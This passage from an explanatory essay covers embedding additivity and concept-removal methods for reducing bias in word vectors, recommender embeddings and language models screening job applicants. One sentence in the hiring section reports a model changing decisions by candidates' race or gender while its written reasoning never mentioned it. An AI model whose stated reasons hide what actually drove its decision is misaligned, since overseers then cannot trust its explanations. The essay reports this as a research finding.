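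These results suggest more sharing between related tasks than the double-addition results did. But Csordás and colleagues point out that two computations can pass through the same neurons and still use different weights. Finding separate neurons for language and physical reasoning also doesn't show whether a model breaks "inside and in contact" into two parts.

### Separate weights don't make embeddings add up

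An embedding can be perfectly additive even if no set of weights computes one concept alone. Let a be 1 if a picture shows "inside" and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for "contact". Suppose that the network receives these already mixed, as the two numbers a + b and a − b, and passes each through a single weight of 1. The embedding is

(a + b, a − b) = a(1, 1) + b(1, −1),

an exact sum of two concept vectors. Yet each weight carries both concepts, so deleting either weight damages both. A mask would find no separate parts here, although the concepts have separate directions.

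Conversely, a network could compute the parts separately and still produce a result that isn't additive. One set of weights could compute a, another could compute b, and a last step could multiply them, so that the output is 1 if both concepts are present and 0 otherwise. If we predict the output for "both" from the other three combinations, as in leave-one-out reconstruction, we get 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 instead of 1. The odd-one-out task doesn't favour either arrangement, and Lepori and colleagues didn't measure whether their networks' embeddings are additive.

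The first arrangement may be common in practice. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for separate subspaces instead of separate neurons. In vision models they could remove content and style separately, and in language models syntax and semantics, although each pair used overlapping neurons. They also found clear separation between tasks in recurrent networks that earlier work had described as lacking modules. So a failure to find separate neurons or weights may only mean that the parts are separate in other coordinates. (Separate subspaces still don't guarantee that embeddings add up, since the vector within one subspace could depend on the other concept.)

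Some evidence suggests that additive structure can make separate computation unnecessary. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied two-step questions, such as going from a film to its director and then to the director's birth year. They applied the model's output vectors to its internal vectors at each layer to see whether the intermediate answer appeared before the final one. When Llama 3 (3 billion parameters) translated a word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym appeared first. For films, the director's name didn't appear, even when the model gave the correct year.

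They then measured how well adding a single fixed vector to the embedding of the question word or title produced the output vector of the answer, just as one difference vector can be used to get from any country to its capital. Across 12 tasks, the better the fixed vector worked, the less the intermediate answer showed up (r² = 0.65), and other models gave similar results. This may mean that the model skips the intermediate step when a single addition gets it close enough to the answer.

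However, Khandelwal and Pavlick scored the fixed vector by cosine similarity and don't describe a comparison with shuffled pairs, so a good score may only mean that the vector leads from films to birth years in general. The director may also be present in a form their method can't read.

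## Does subtracting a concept remove bias?

Subtracting a concept from embeddings can reduce bias, but it seldom removes every trace of the concept. After researchers removed a gender direction from word vectors, a classifier could still tell most stereotypically female words from stereotypically male ones. Newer methods can prevent linear classifiers from detecting the concept, but non-linear ones may still detect it. Whether removal makes decisions fairer is a separate question. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that it can. Editing four language models that were screening job applicants reduced racial gaps in interview rates from up to 11 percentage points to below 2.5.

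### Three ways to remove a concept

Concept removal means changing embeddings so that nobody can read a chosen concept, such as gender, from them. Let g be a vector of length 1 that points towards "female", so that v · g measures how female an embedding v is. There are three common ways to edit v:

- Subtract a fixed vector: v′ = v − cg, with the same number c for every item.
- Project the concept out: v′ = v − (v · g)g, which takes away exactly as much of g as the item has.
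- Move every item to a common value b along g: v′ = v − (v · g − b)g. This is called an affine edit.

Here is what they do to two invented embeddings if g = (0.6, 0.8), c = 5 and b = 7.5:

| | nurse | engineer | Amount of g in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 11) | (7, 1) | 10 and 5 |
| Fixed vector subtracted | (−1, 7) | (4, −3) | 5 and 0 |
| Concept projected out | (−4, 3) | (4, −3) | 0 and 0 |
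| Affine edit | (0.5, 9) | (8.5, 3) | 7.5 and 7.5 |

Subtracting a fixed vector doesn't hide anything. "Nurse" is still 5 units more female than "engineer", because all the embeddings have moved together. The distances between them are unchanged, and a linear classifier only has to adjust its threshold. (Cosines do change, so a bias score based on cosines may fall anyway.)

The other two edits close the gap, and they produce the same distances between items because their results differ only by the constant vector 7.5g. But the affine edit moves the embeddings less, shifting "nurse" by 2.5 units instead of 10. This matters inside a network because later layers were trained on vectors in a certain range.

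### The gender direction in word vectors

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known attempt to remove a concept. Its title is an analogy they got from the Google News word vectors. The occupations closest to "she" were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those closest to "he" were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". An occupation's position between "she" and "he" correlated with how stereotypically female or male American crowd workers considered it (correlation 0.51).

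To find g, the researchers took the difference vectors of ten word pairs, such as she − he and woman − man. These differences weren't parallel, but one direction, identified by principal component analysis, accounted for most of their variation. The researchers then edited the word vectors in two steps.

The first step, "neutralize", removes the g component from the vector of every word that isn't gendered by definition, then rescales the vector to length 1. Words that are gendered by definition, like "queen", keep their gender. The researchers picked 218 of these words with the help of dictionary definitions, and a classifier extended the list to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases.

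The second step, "equalize", makes pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" identical in everything except gender. Suppose that the three entries of a vector stand for gender, law and childcare:

- grandmother = (0.6, 0, 0.8)
- grandfather = (−0.6, 0.8, 0)
- babysit = (0, 0, 1)

"Babysit" has a dot product of 0.8 with "grandmother" and 0 with "grandfather". Equalizing replaces the second and third entries of both grandparent vectors with their averages and adjusts the gender entry to keep each vector's length at 1. This gives (0.82, 0.4, 0.4) and (−0.82, 0.4, 0.4), so "babysit" is equally close to both.

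The example also shows that equalizing can remove part of a word's meaning. "Grandfather" has a legal meaning, since to grandfather a regulation is to exempt existing cases from it. Equalizing moves half of this meaning from "grandfather" to "grandmother." Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer a softer version of the method, but it was less effective at removing bias.

To test the main version, they had a program generate the 150 best analogies to she–he, and ten people judged each one. Most of the ten considered 19% of the analogies stereotyped before the edit and 6% after it. Scores on standard tests hardly changed, with accuracy on one analogy test staying at 57.0%. For "he is to doctor as she is to what?", the answer changed from "nurse" to "physician". Nissim and colleagues objected to such tests because the program only returns pairs of different words, so it couldn't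 have given "doctor" as the answer.

The researchers also looked for bias between pairs of supposedly neutral words. The occupations most associated with softball rather than football were "pitcher", "bookkeeper" and "receptionist". By their measure, which compares the similarity of two words before and after projecting out g, gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". After the edit, "receptionist" was no longer among the top five, but "bookkeeper" still came fourth.

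### What the neighbours reveal

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of this indirect bias survives. They tested the edited vectors, along with vectors from a method by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues (2018), which trains new embeddings so that most of the gender information ends up in the last entry, where one can simply delete it. For each method, "before" refers to comparable vectors without any removal:

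| Test | Projection: before | Projection: after | Deleted entry: before | Deleted entry: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters of words match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Non-linear classifier predicts gender | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation between a profession's original bias and its number of male-biased neighbours | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

In the first test, a standard algorithm sorted the 500 most female-biased and the 500 most male-biased words, as measured in the original vectors, into two clusters without gender labels. In the second, a classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others. Gender remained easy to recover in both tests.

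This is possible because biased words differ in more than their position along g. Suppose g is (1, 0), stereotypically female words have an average vector of (2, 3), and stereotypically male words have an average of (−2, −1). Projecting out g changes the averages to (0, 3) and (0, −1). The groups are closer together, but still 4 units apart. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

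Some of what remains after the subtraction is probably subject matter rather than gender bias. The most biased words include "bra" and "breastfeeding" on one side and "training camp" on the other, and words about clothes or sport would cluster together even in text free of stereotypes. The tests don't distinguish this clustering from prejudice. But Gonen and Goldberg are worried about how programs will use the vectors. A program that screens CVs could learn from past decisions to prefer certain words associated with men, then extend that preference to other such words, without using the direction from "he" to "she".

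### One direction or many?

If one direction isn't enough, an obvious response is to remove more. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let classifiers find the directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the embeddings.
2. Project out the direction that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

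"Null It Out" (Ravfogel et al., 2020) tested repeated subtraction on GloVe word vectors, using 7,500 each of male-biased, female-biased and neutral words. Each round trained a linear classifier to predict gender bias, then removed the directions it used from the vectors. At first, a linear classifier could separate male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, about the same as guessing, but a small neural network could still separate them with 85.0% accuracy.

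Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions. If so, a single vector represents gender very poorly. But the number of directions they found may partly reflect their method. The direction that best predicts a concept can differ from the direction along which the embeddings vary with it, just as the direction that best predicts toxicity can differ from the one that best reduces it.

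Suppose the average female-biased word differs from the average male-biased word by d = (1, 0), but the classifier uses w = (0.71, −0.71) because the second entry helps cancel out unrelated variation. Projecting w out of d leaves (0.5, 0.5). The averages still differ, so another classifier can find the concept, and another round of projection is needed. Projecting out d itself would have made the averages equal in one step.

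*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) supports this explanation. It reports that a single projection based on the averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds did. The single projection also changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less, so it lost less unrelated information. However, the 35 rounds scored better on a standard test of association between groups of words.

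This doesn't show that subtracting the original gender direction removes bias, since that direction came from only ten pairs of explicitly gendered words. The difference between the averages of thousands of biased words also includes what "nurse" and "receptionist" share with each other but not with "she".

### What a linear guarantee covers

LEACE, a method by Nora Belrose and colleagues (2023), also makes the average embedding the same for every value of the concept. According to Karvonen and Marks, Belrose and colleagues showed that this can achieve perfect linear erasure. Many edits would equalize the averages, and LEACE uses the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by average squared distance.

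LEACE guarantees that a linear classifier trained to predict the concept from the embeddings does no better than one that ignores them. A linear classifier gives each item a score w · v + a, so a group's average score depends only on the group's average embedding. If women and men have the same average embedding, they have the same average score. The usual training losses are convex, so the average loss over a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average score. The classifier would therefore do at least as well by giving everyone that one score, regardless of their embedding.

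Non-linear classifiers can still detect a concept after LEACE. Suppose two women have embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two men have embeddings (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But a non-linear classifier can separate the groups by multiplying the two entries, which gives 1 for both women and −1 for both men.

The guarantee is about training loss, not the number of correct answers. In the same example, a straight line that separates (1, 1) from the other three points classifies three of the four people correctly. A classifier trained in the usual way won't find this line, because it minimises its loss by giving everyone a 50% chance of being a woman. The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to compute the averages, and holds approximately for new data.

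*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to remove non-linear information as well. It trains a neural network to predict the concept. If f(v) is the logarithm of the odds that the network assigns to the concept, the edit is

v′ = v − f(v) ∇f(v) / ‖∇f(v)‖²,

where ∇f(v) is the direction in which f increases fastest at v. If f is just a dot product with a fixed vector, this is ordinary projection. Otherwise the direction varies from item to item. After each edit, the method trains another network and repeats the process. But a different kind of classifier might still find something, so success depends on which classifiers one tries.

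How much protection is enough depends on how the embeddings are used afterwards. The last step of a typical neural classifier is linear, so Ravfogel and colleagues take a trained network, remove the concept from the vectors that enter this step, and retrain only that step. A linear guarantee suits this setup because no later layers can use non-linear traces of the concept. Removing a concept in the middle of a network is riskier because the later layers are non-linear.

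Even when no linear classifier can detect a concept across a whole dataset, one can sometimes detect it within parts of the data. Suppose one entry of the embedding averages 1 unit higher for women than for men among nurses, but 1 unit lower among surgeons. If all four groups are the same size, the overall averages for women and men are equal, yet a linear classifier could tell women from men within either profession. Ravfogel and colleagues raise this problem and address it by training each round's classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession.

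If embeddings were additive, so that each person's embedding was the sum of a profession vector, a gender vector and something unrelated to gender, the gap between women and men would be the same in every profession, and removing it once would be enough for all of them. How well removal works therefore depends partly on how additive the embeddings are.

### Film ratings and photographs

The embeddings of film-site users are a promising case, since their averages by gender and age are close to additive. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *EXTRACT*, tried to remove gender from them while still predicting how people would rate films. A linear classifier could originally tell users' gender with 73% accuracy. Ten rounds of projection reduced this to 54%. These are the results for several methods, where a lower rating error is better:

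| Embeddings | Gender classifier | Rating error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50% | 1.26 |
| Trained, nothing removed | 73% | 0.88 |
| Projection | 54% | 0.93 |
| Retraining with a penalty | 58% | 0.96 |
| Bose and Hamilton's filters | 53% | 0.92 |

For the penalty method, Guo and colleagues retrained the embeddings from scratch and added the distance between the average woman and the average man to the training loss. The table shows the strongest of three penalties. It did worse than projection on both measures, even though projection requires no retraining.

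Avishek Bose and William Hamilton (2019) instead train a filter for each attribute, such as gender or age. Each filter is a small network that changes the embedding, trained against another network that tries to guess the attribute. Users could choose which attributes to hide, and the system would combine the corresponding filters. Combining filters differs from adding concept vectors because a filter can make any change it has learned. The filters did slightly better than projection in both columns. Guo and colleagues argue that their methods are easier to understand, since projection removes a known direction and works on existing embeddings.

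Some of the loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. If women and men tend to like different films, removing gender also removes some information about their taste. Training reduced the rating error by 0.38 compared with untrained embeddings, and removing gender raised it by 0.05, or about 13% of that improvement. Removing age raised the error more, from 0.88 to 1.01, which is about a third of the improvement from training. A classifier could still tell users over 50 from younger ones with 62% accuracy, down from 72%.

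For concepts with many values, Guo and colleagues compute each group's average embedding and shift the groups so that their averages coincide. If three groups have averages of (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 6), the centre of these averages is (1, 2), so the groups move by (1, 2), (−2, 2) and (1, −4). Because this subtracts a different vector from each group, it works when subtracting a fixed vector doesn't.

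One test of the method used embeddings of scientific papers from 20 conferences. A classifier's accuracy at identifying a paper's conference fell from 55% to 10%, below the 13% baseline. The embeddings also became worse at predicting links, such as which papers cite each other. The right answer was among the top ten predictions 21% of the time, down from 29%. Applying the shift to a new paper also requires knowing its conference, which is the information the method is meant to hide.

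With CLIP, one can remove a concept from the captions without changing the images. Trager and colleagues reduced bias this way using ideal words, the concept vectors they get by averaging over combinations. Suppose CLIP has to sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. A plain caption about a waterbird may also match pictures of water, so CLIP could misclassify a landbird beside a lake. Averaging the waterbird caption over land and water backgrounds gives a vector that favours neither background. But the images' embeddings still contain the background, so this changes one classification task and doesn't erase the concept from the model.

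### Bias against combinations of identities

Black women, for example, can face prejudice that isn't just prejudice against Black people plus prejudice against women. In *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) extended concept removal to this kind of intersectional bias. They paired about 40 words for gender with about 40 words for race, giving roughly 1,600 combined identities, and represented each identity by adding the two word vectors or joining them end to end.

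The researchers tried to remove warmth and competence, the two main dimensions of stereotypes according to a theory in social psychology. For each concept, they found a direction from 15 pairs of opposites, such as "genuine" and "fake". They compared subtraction, projection and a more cautious version of projection on three sets of word vectors.

The sums have a basic limitation. If p is a gender word, q is a race word and u is the warmth direction, then

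(p + q) · u = p · u + q · u.

When two word vectors are added, the warmth of the combination is always the sum of the separate warmths. The combined vector therefore can't contain any bias specific to the combination, which is what makes intersectional bias different. Joining the vectors end to end doesn't help, since it only places the two words side by side. Capturing intersectional bias would require embeddings of the combinations themselves, taken from text about the people they describe.

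The scores are also hard to interpret as evidence that bias fell. One score compares the identities' ranking by similarity to words about warmth and competence before and after removal. For the sums, the rank correlation averaged 0.9986, which Kocadag and colleagues take as a sign that the embeddings kept their meaning. But similarity to those words would also measure the stereotype. If the groups closest to "friendly" before removal are still the closest afterwards, removal may have done very little.

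The other score, the share of analogies completed correctly using the edited vectors, averaged about 9% for the combined identities. The paper gives no score for the same identities before removal. The researchers didn't test the vectors in any application, and they acknowledge that their scores relate only indirectly to practical performance.

### Hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks measured decisions directly by giving language models real CVs for jobs in information technology and asking whether to interview the candidate. They changed only the names and pronouns on each CV to suggest different races and genders, so any difference in interview rates between the versions is due to those changes.

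Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, which kept bias close to zero in simple tests. But when the researchers added details about the employer, such as text from Meta's careers page, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. This happened even when they deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text.

The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs depending on the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

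To remove the bias, the researchers used an affine edit on four open models from Mistral and Google:

1. Collect the model's activations on invented texts about people of different races and genders, from an existing dataset.
2. At each layer, subtract the average activation for one group from the average for the other, and divide each entry by how much it normally varies.
3. Scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction for race and another for gender.
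4. While the model reads a CV, move every token's activation to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction, in every layer.

The edit reduced bias to below 1 percentage point in most cases and below 2.5 in all of them. The directions came from a different kind of text than the CVs, so they can't just reflect the wording of the test. Another test used CVs that had no names but mentioned an alumni network from either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured the CVs that mentioned historically Black universities, and the edit removed most of the difference.

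In a 2025 study cited by Karvonen and Marks, Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan removed a race subspace from two smaller models. This cut bias by about half, but the results didn't carry over well to prompts with a different format.

The edit lacks LEACE's guarantee. Dividing by the normal variation tilts the direction away from the difference between the two groups' averages, so those averages can still differ afterwards. The directions for race and gender may also overlap, in which case moving an activation along one shifts it along the other. But Karvonen and Marks wanted to stop race and gender from affecting decisions, and don't claim to have erased them from the models. Testing decisions directly is better evidence of whether the edit achieves that aim than a classifier's accuracy.

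The table shows the cost, using a standard test of general knowledge (MMLU) and the share of candidates accepted in the realistic setting:

| Model | Knowledge test, before | Knowledge test, after | Accepted, before | Accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
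| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Scores on the knowledge test fell slightly for three of the models and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. In early experiments, the researchers projected the directions out completely instead of moving activations to the midpoint. This worked for the Mistral and Gemma-2 models, but it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

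The edit also seems to have made Gemma-3 12B more likely to accept anyone, whatever their race. Its overall acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67%. The largest racial gap in any of the four models was 11 points. With a gap that large, Gemma would have accepted about 48% of one group and 59% of the other before the edit. Correcting the bias should have produced a rate between those two, so it can't explain the rise, although Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes mainly to it. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

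The experiment also doesn't measure whether the edited models choose better candidates. Equal treatment of identical CVs is one kind of fairness, and a model could achieve it by accepting people at random. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly note that hiding a concept from a classifier, as their method does, doesn't in general guarantee equal error rates for different groups.
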